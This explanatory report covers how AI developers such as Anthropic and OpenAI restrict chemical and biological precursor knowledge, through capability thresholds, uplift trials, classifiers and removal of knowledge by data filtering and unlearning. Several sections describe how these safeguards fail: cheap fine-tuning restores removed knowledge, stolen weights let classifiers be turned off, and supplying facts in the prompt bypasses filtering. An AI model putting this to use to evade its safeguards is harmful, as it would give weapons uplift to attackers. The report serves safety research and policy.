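# Restricting AI access to chemical and biological precursor knowledge

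## What precursor knowledge is and why developers restrict it

Companies that build general-purpose AI assistants, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), try to prevent their products from helping anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. Much of the knowledge involved concerns precursors, the substances and starting materials used to make other things, and industrial chemists, pharmacists and vaccine researchers rely on it daily. A company that blocks all of it fails those users, but leaving it unrestricted may give a would-be attacker expertise that he could not easily find elsewhere.

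### Precursors in chemistry and biology

In chemistry, a precursor is a compound that takes part in a reaction that produces another compound. The term describes a role, so one firm's finished product may be another firm's precursor. In discussions of weapons, it more narrowly means a substance that has lawful uses but could also be used to make a weapon.

Most precursors are everyday industrial or laboratory goods, because compounds that react readily and predictably with many others are useful intermediates in making plastics, dyes, pesticides and medicines. Similarly, a decongestant in common cold remedies is also a starting material for an illegal stimulant, so pharmacies in many countries sell it but limit how much one customer may buy. Treaties on chemical weapons also list precursors alongside the weapons themselves.

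Biologists use "precursor" more loosely than chemists do. In biochemistry, a precursor is a compound that comes before another in a metabolic pathway. In discussions of biological weapons, it can mean any starting material, such as a microbial strain, a cell line or a length of synthetic DNA. Quantity matters less than in chemistry because living organisms multiply, whereas a chemical reaction consumes its ingredients in fixed proportions and so needs a large amount of precursor to make a large amount of product.

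Knowledge about either sort of precursor is usually dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's post about the restrictions on one of its most capable models, gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

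### Four kinds of help

An assistant can help with precursors in four ways. It can state general facts, such as what a compound is, which industries use it and how toxic it is. It can compare candidate materials for some purpose by price, purity or ease of handling. It can supply a procedure, with ordered instructions, conditions and equipment. And it can troubleshoot, suggesting a cause and a remedy when a user describes a failed batch or a culture that will not grow, perhaps many times during a project.

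Developers worry most about procedures and troubleshooting, because these are the hardest to find in a library. Withholding general facts about precursors achieves little, since they are in textbooks, but a textbook cannot diagnose a novice's particular failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the danger as help that goes well beyond what the public internet offers and so could raise novices to the level of experts. The concern is an attacker who uses a model throughout a complex project lasting months. Much of what such a person lacks is tacit knowledge, the practical skill of turning theory into results, which specialists normally learn through laboratory work.

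The same reasoning explains why Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons and, for now, leaves radiological and nuclear ones out of its main analysis. Knowledge can speed up a chemical or biological project far more than a nuclear one, which is limited by access to materials. Where the ingredients can be bought openly, know-how is much of the remaining barrier.

It is unclear how much an assistant lowers that barrier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a virology test that included images, compared with 22.1% for human experts. But Anthropic concedes that it is hard to judge real danger from such results, because it does not know how skilled the likely attackers are, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and evaluators must test models on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Uplift trials measure the effect more directly by comparing people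 working with and without AI.

### One question, two askers

A developer cannot decide which requests to refuse based only on the kind of help requested. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer to choose a target, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. The wording is identical in both cases, so the risk depends on who is asking and why.

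A fact that bears closely on one dangerous step may deserve more caution than a procedure that thousands of laboratories follow. In an example grading of pathogen biology, Wybitul places viral surface proteins in the high-risk tier and protocols for CRISPR, a widely used gene-editing technique, in the moderate tier. The grading is not based on measurements.

A developer that judges such a request by its text alone can make two errors: over-refusal, which blocks a legitimate request, and under-refusal, which answers one that serves harm. A stricter rule produces more over-refusals and fewer under-refusals. Even a careful reading can't eliminate both errors, because the text doesn't establish the user's purpose. Developers can train a model to infer that purpose from the conversation, but the user supplies the conversation and can invent a purpose. Anthropic similarly notes that sophisticated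 attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

A scientific career does not prove that a person's purpose is harmless. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that it had blocked scientists who, by the company's account, were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, lists biological misuse as one of seven areas of harm. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, the misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more restricted Fable and Mythos.

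### The thresholds and the models that reach them

Developers decide how strict to be by testing each new model against written capability thresholds. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological (CB) weapons.

CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic first applied the matching safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that model had performed better than its predecessors in internal tests at advising novices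 on biological weapons.

CB-2 covers novel weapons. In February 2026, a model met the definition if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to produce a weapon whose damage might go far beyond that of COVID-19. By August, Anthropic had changed the wording to require that a model "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports from the August edition of the company's risk report. In that edition, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but holds that they still fall short of CB-2. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording covers only substitution for scarce experts and leaves out the other ways a model might help.

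The system card for Mythos 5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, supports the objection. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Under the February wording, that comes close to meeting the CB-2 threshold, although the weapon would also have to be worse than a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. A rating below CB-2 is therefore less reassuring in late 2026 than it was at the start of the year.

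For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found CB-1 capabilities and no CB-2 capabilities, "with some uncertainty". Expert testers had found the model weak at original ideas and strategic judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

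In its public report of October 2, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, and none of them as having reached CB-2. The company says it cannot tell with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution. The inclusion of Haiku 5.5 is surprising because it is the small, fast model of the range. In February its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, still ran under the lighter protections that Anthropic keeps for less capable systems.

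Models with the same CB-1 status can differ considerably in what they will answer. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 use the filters Anthropic built for Opus 5, which are meant to block help with known weapons. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have broader filters that also restrict dual-use biology research. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, but its safeguards allow more life sciences work, and Anthropic offers it mainly to users it has vetted. Anthropic kept this division when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, though *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1.

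OpenAI's counterpart to CB-1 is the "High" level for biology and chemistry in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of thresholds. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. The level above it, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat and is roughly equivalent to CB-2. OpenAI first treated a product as High in this field in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 a month later. Like Anthropic, it presented the step as a precaution.

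### Why biology ranks above chemistry

Both of Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the company gives priority to biological threats with pandemic potential, mainly because of their scale. A pathogen that spreads from person to person can cause a catastrophe from a single release, so the expected harm is large even if hardly anyone attempts it. The company cites a United Nations estimate that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over 2020 and 2021. The effects of a chemical attack stay local, so an attacker would probably have to mount many smaller attacks to reach a comparable toll, and the authorities would have chances to detect the campaign before then.

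Anthropic also considers how much of the harm is attributable to AI. It believes that shortages of knowledge, skill and automation hold back biological attackers in particular, and that an AI model could relieve these shortages.

Anthropic ranks biological threats above chemical ones because it counts only catastrophes. Chemical weapons have killed many people, but a single attack would be a disaster for a city without being catastrophic in Anthropic's sense. Someone more concerned with the most likely attack than the worst one could reasonably rank chemical threats higher. Anthropic says it will continue to examine chemical threats, and its CB-1 filters cover both. Still, the ranking affects what evidence is available. The tests for novel weapons that Anthropic reported in February focused on biology, and its broadest restrictions are on biology research. Chemical precursors, for which quantity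 is a better sign of purpose, have received less attention.

### Isolating the knowledge or bounding the request

A developer can respond to the dual-use problem with isolation, which keeps a body of knowledge from all of a general assistant's users. The developer may leave the knowledge out of the training data, confine it to a part of the model that engineers can remove, or block answers that use it. Anthropic removed some training data to weaken dangerous capabilities in Opus 4.6, but admitted that a sophisticated attacker who stole the model might restore them with further training. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers for prohibited content.

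Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while engineers refined the classifier. In August 2026 a revised classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. Questions about lab results or school biology now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is unusable for professional biology and drug development. The company had anticipated this difficulty in February, when it wrote that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously slow beneficial research, and that it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the downsides for society.

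The other approach is to give each user a request scope, which is the set of requests that user may make, limited by subject, scale, duration, purpose and level of detail. Users could then have partial access to a subject such as virology. A school teacher's scope might include general explanations of how vaccines work but no laboratory protocols. A vaccine laboratory's might include detailed help with one named strain, at research scale, until its project ends.

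Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. *Expanding support for scientists* says that biology and chemistry researchers remain limited to the company's Opus-class models for now, and that it is working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Such a programme varies the restrictions according to who the user is. Limits on quantity or project length would go further and require more of the developer, who would have to confirm what users are doing as well as who they are, and notice when a series of permitted requests adds up to a forbidden project.

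## How much AI help adds to an attempt at a chemical or biological weapon

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and what similar people achieve without it. A model gives no uplift by writing out a correct laboratory procedure that the person could have found in a textbook, but it may help someone who did not know where to begin, even if it gets many details wrong.

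The result depends on what the people without the model are allowed to use and on the baseline year. Anthropic holds that the fair comparison is with the most easily accessible alternative, which for now is the internet. Its 2025 tests compared results with what people could do using 2023 tools, and OpenAI's framework uses a 2021 baseline. An old baseline makes a new model look more dangerous, because free tools have improved since then. But it also stops a developer from declaring each new model safe because the last one was nearly as capable.

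Researchers usually state uplift as a ratio, which means little without the success rates it compares. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both twofold, but after the first, 98% of people still fail.

### Why a test score is not a measure of uplift

Developers rely heavily on question-and-answer biology tests because they can run them cheaply on every new model. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models mostly scored below human experts on the public multiple-choice tests in early 2023, but now clearly outscore the experts on most of them, often with near-maximum scores. Once every new model passes a test, developers can no longer use it to determine which model is more dangerous.

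Even a hard test measures how well a model answers questions, not how well a person can use it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 39.7% on the virology test with images, where experts average 22.1%. But when Anthropic had people plan a biological weapon, the plans of those who used that model scored only about one and a half times as high as the plans of those who had the internet alone. Experts write the test questions in technical terms, and the model only has to answer them. A novice in a lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful reply, judge whether the reply is right, and then follow it by hand.

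Scores can also understate a model's ability. In reviewing the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR examined a test that required both the model and human specialists to analyse and design RNA sequences. It estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money, so the model might have done better with a larger computing budget.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic ran its best-known uplift trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The model-assisted groups could also use a version of Claude that had its research tools but no safeguards, and they received no hints on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

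Anthropic reported an average score of 25% (± 13 points) for the control group and 63% (± 13) for people using Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. People using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (± 11), or 1.70 times the control score, although their early version was probably weaker than the released one. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the uplift from the older Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 times. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to stop the plan from working.

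Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but the company considered it too close to rule out danger and released the model under stricter safeguards. The scores support that caution. The control group scored 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%, which is only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score and well within the margin of error.

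The upper limit is harder to defend. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have been an uplift of 4 times, and no model could have reached 5 times in this trial. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but participants could reach that only if it refers to a score rather than a gain over the control group.

These figures are also getting old. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the 63% and the 2.53 times among its evidence on Opus 4.6, but noted that they came from Opus 4 and that it had not repeated the trial. It keeps these expensive trials for weaker models, where it has to decide whether lighter protections are enough, so it knows less precisely how much its strongest models help a novice planner. Other developers had published even less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a campaign group's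 comparison of seven AI companies, lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic itself calls such written exercises much weaker than a real-world test, because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together stand in for building a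 virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to deliver genes.

The conditions were meant to resemble those of a novice working alone. Staff taught safety but provided no protocols or equipment training, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

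The main measure, fixed in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit from AI.

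Because so few participants succeeded, the trial was likely to detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculate that a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it does show that the work was hard for novices with or without AI.

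After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than one fixed beforehand, but this one agrees with what the researchers saw in the lab, where the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

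The clearest benefit came in growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to the paper, funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main analysis before they knew which participants were in which group, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

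### Why better plans did not bring more successes

The two trials' results seem to conflict because the trials measured different things. Deloitte's rubric gave credit for each correct part of a plan, whereas a laboratory project fails if any essential part is wrong. A plan that improves from three correct steps out of ten to six doubles its score but still cannot work. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, but every plan in Anthropic's trial had critical failures, which suggests that the group's plans improved but still would not have worked.

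A made-up example shows how a single hard step affects the numbers. Suppose a project has five independent stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of passing each of the first four but only a 5% chance of passing the fifth. About 0.3% of novices would complete the project. If AI help raised the chance at each of the first four stages to 80% and did nothing for the fifth, about 2% would complete it. That is more than a sixfold uplift, but the expected number of successes among 77 people with AI help would still be below two, so a small trial could easily miss the effect. A developer worried about thousands of potential attackers would still need to take it into account, because a low success rate may still produce a success over many attempts.

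The laboratory records also show that participants readily obtained step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Assembling DNA was harder because the models had to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices had little to check the models' answers against, so they could miss mistakes that an expert might have caught.

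Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more were not measurably more successful at growing cells. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

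### Chemistry: a list of molecules and a trial with ten chemists

The trials so far all concern biology. In chemistry, the most cited experiment predates ChatGPT and did not involve a general assistant. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, investigated how someone might misuse its software. It did this for a Swiss government institute that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The software proposes new molecules and predicts their properties, including toxicity, normally so that chemists can avoid the harmful ones. The researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead and published the results in 2022. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and many compounds that appeared to be new.

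In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) stress that the experiment needed only public data, some programming and a 2015 Mac. They conclude that AI may put chemical weapons within reach of people who lack the resources to make them today. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because its output was only a list of structures with predicted toxicity. The company made none of them, and some of the predictions may well be wrong.

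A structure describes a molecule but does not explain how to make it. Anyone trying to make it still needs a workable route, precursors, equipment and enough skill to survive the work, and the product must then remain stable and reach its victims. Chaudhry and Klein list knowledge of chemistry, materials, a laboratory and a means of delivery among the essential steps. An attacker also does not need new molecules, since the known chemical weapons are deadly enough. The novelty matters more to the authorities because, as the brief notes, most of the new compounds and their key precursors were not on any government watch-list.

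General assistants might help with the steps that the 2022 software left out, but developers were slow to measure this. In May 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analyses by the British and American government AI safety institutes. By the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had run a small trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model on a task involving a novel chemical agent, and three others did the same task with only the internet. Each worked independently, and outside experts graded the results.

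Anthropic reports that uplift in this exercise "clustered at moderate" and that participants felt the model had made up for expertise they lacked. The attacks they devised were plausible on paper but relied on untested physical assumptions and required production at a scale the model had no solution for. Participants using the model did significantly better than the control group, which used the internet. However, Anthropic published no scores for either group, and the control group had only three people, so one unusually good or bad chemist could change the comparison. The result is a reason to take chemical uplift seriously, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how large that uplift is.

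Chemical weapons specialists who questioned the model for Anthropic were more impressed than the trial alone would suggest. They rated its help as close to a specialist's, higher than the typical rating in biology. It was good at comparing the properties of candidate substances and correcting known points of failure in established procedures. But it made arithmetic errors, lost track of constraints in long sessions and gave invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to recalculate the figures to be sure. Carrying out its instructions for larger-scale production still required trained chemists.

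Anthropic's chemistry evidence still comes from very few people. According to MCNAIR, only three experts assessed the chemical uplift of the later Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical or biological findings on that model.

### What Mythos 5 adds for trained people

The evidence of uplift is stronger for people like the chemists in the Mythos 5 trial, who were already far more skilled than the novices in the Boston laboratory. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It also judged that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and that it might now replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Anthropic stopped short of declaring the model CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended invention and at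 recovering from critical errors.

The strongest support for this assessment came from a harmless exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using AI and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better and more feasible designs than any of the three pairs with one. Outside graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

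The exercise had only six pairs, and all of them had the model, so it did not measure what people achieve without it. The time saving is based on the graders' estimates. The exercise does suggest that a competent biologist with a strong model and someone skilled in using it can match a specialist on paper. It ended at the design stage, so no one had to make the idea work in a laboratory or a field.

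Trials on a more dangerous subject show progress, but participants still make many errors. In one, scientists with doctorates had to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic would rule out danger if the protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical failures each. In February 2026, it reported an average of 5.6 for people using Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, an unofficial web summary of the system card for the later Mythos Preview, gives 4.3 for people using that model and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The two figures for Opus 4.6 do not match, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. By either figure, people using Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures, but their average was still more than twice the threshold for ruling out danger.

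Smaller models appear to add less. In June 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. This was the company's overall assessment, not the result of a trial.

### Does hands-on skill still hold attackers back?

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerns people who already have resources and training. For everyone else, the dispute is over hands-on skill. One view is that this skill is the main barrier to making a weapon, and that a chatbot cannot provide the skill because people learn it by watching others and repeating the work. The low success rates in the trial by Hong and colleagues fit this view, as does the popularity of YouTube, where a novice can watch someone perform a technique. The limits that Anthropic's chemists ran into also fit it. A model can describe how to scale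 up a reaction, but someone who has never done it will not know which departures from the description matter.

Others argue that models already supply part of this skill and that observers have overrated the barrier. Some of the experts Anthropic surveyed think practical skill matters less than people assume. The laboratory trial also offers some evidence for this view. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cultures, which students traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded without AI, and the AI group did better and finished sooner.

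The failures in assembling DNA also fit the second view better than they first appear to. The models gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors of knowledge rather than manual technique, so better models can correct them without anyone becoming more skilful. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had exceeded the human baseline on a test of planning such DNA work by February 2026, whereas Sonnet 4, one of the models available in the 2025 trial, had fallen just short of it. It is less certain that novices would benefit, since many in the trial struggled to get information that the models could already provide.

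The trial therefore does not settle how much today's models help a novice. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst case. But their setting was also easier than an attacker's in important ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos 5 do not settle the question either, because each ended in advice, a written plan or a computer-generated design rather than laboratory work. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models and more participants would be the most direct way to resolve it.

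*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of those surveyed, 70% believed that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main danger was the help AI gives to less-skilled actors and states.

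Anthropic reports that, in the chemical tests, Mythos 5 helped users more when they had more scientific expertise, though non-specialists also benefited. If that pattern holds, trained scientists would gain the most from an unrestricted model. They already have the practical skills and are also the hardest to distinguish from legitimate users.

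## Keeping the knowledge out of the model or in a removable part of it

A developer that cannot tell a dangerous chemist from a legitimate one can try to build a model that is of little use to either. Most safeguards leave the knowledge inside the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers on what users ask, but a user who gets past these safeguards can still reach the knowledge. Someone who steals the model, or downloads one that its developer has published, can turn the classifiers off.

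A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it into a useful assistant by training it for a much shorter time on selected text. Anyone else who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and may be able to teach it what the developer removed. Researchers therefore judge a removal method by its tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to restore the knowledge.

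### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to delete the relevant text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology closely related to weapons work. They came from EleutherAI (a research group that publishes its models openly), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

They began with a blocklist of key terms, which an AI model extracted from 24,453 documents classed in an existing research dataset as close to hazardous biology. A program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to raise concern and stayed in without further review. Simple word searches take little compute, so this step made the rest of the filtering practical.

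A blocklist also catches harmless documents, since a page on hospital hygiene may mention pathogens several times. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to identify which of the text caught by the blocklist was really about the sensitive subjects. This review used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the blocklist caught. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it cut the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

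O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model has to rate each answer without seeing the others. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated after training with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

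Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension, 53 academic subjects, and school and college biology. But the researchers left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap heavily with the material they had removed. The tests therefore show that a filter can leave knowledge of history and physics intact, but they provide little evidence about how well a filtered model answers a virologist's legitimate questions.

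The filtered models were also hard to tamper with. They resisted fine-tuning on the kind of text the researchers had deleted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the deleted material.

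This is a large improvement, but the earlier standard was low. A group that later studied filtering in protein models estimated that the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and his colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, but argue that obtaining good text to train on is harder for an attacker. The dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is weaker for precursor chemistry, because much of the relevant text is in ordinary textbooks and journals.

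Besides filtering out sensitive documents, the researchers tried teaching models false biology. They had an AI system rewrite the documents with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

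### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the supplied text, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

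This is a serious weakness in an assistant that can search the web. The researchers reply that such an assistant adds little, since anyone who can run the search can also read the results. That argument holds for plain facts but less well for troubleshooting, because a filtered model with good general reasoning could apply the page it finds to a novice's own failed batch.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive literature only for trusted users.

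### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so developers would rather remove knowledge from a model they already have. Methods for doing this are called unlearning. RMU fine-tunes the model until text on the unwanted subject produces a random internal signal. MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next word in such text equal probability.

Both look effective until someone fine-tunes the model again. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied MaxEnt to a model with 800 million weights, then fine-tuned it on about half a million tokens from the subject it had supposedly forgotten. Most of the lost ability came back. The usual explanation is that unlearning changes how a model expresses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo a superficial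 change. If the model had never seen the text, the attacker would have to teach it the subject.

### Training against the subject: DETER

Filters make mistakes, and a model may learn a good deal about a forbidden subject from the documents they miss. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, use the deleted documents to counter this. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

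They first removed the most medical documents from the training data, up to 20% of all tokens. They then pretrained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step backwards on a selection of the most medical of the deleted documents. An ordinary training step changes the weights *w* so as to reduce the loss *L*, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A suppression step changes them so as to increase it. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the two steps are:

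ordinary step, on permitted text: w ← w − η∇L(w)

suppression step, on medical text: w ← w + cη∇L(w)

Here η is the size of an ordinary step and *c* sets how much larger the suppression step is. Glarou and Jaggi used *c* = 5 for most models and *c* = 3 for the largest.

They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. For a model with about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 0.23 million after a finer filter that hides single medical words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents. With suppression during pretraining, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, 20.36 times as many as with filtering alone. This multiple was only about 3 for the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, and rose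 with each increase in model size.

The relative gain is impressive, but the attack still requires very little training. Those 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of what the model saw in pretraining, and no method kept the attacker from reaching the target. Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here but withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two experiments used different tests. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions about the missing subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical prose. A model can probably improve at that by picking up the style of medical papers before it learns much medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested medical questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the one with filtering alone, although by the end the finer word-by-word filter was as effective as suppression.

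Suppression also did some damage to related knowledge. In the largest model, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.16 on general questions and 4.09 on medical ones. Filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.44, so most of this harm came from deleting the documents. Starting the suppression later in pretraining made the knowledge harder to restore, but at the 521-million-weight scale it also did more harm to biology knowledge.

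### Filtering in protein models

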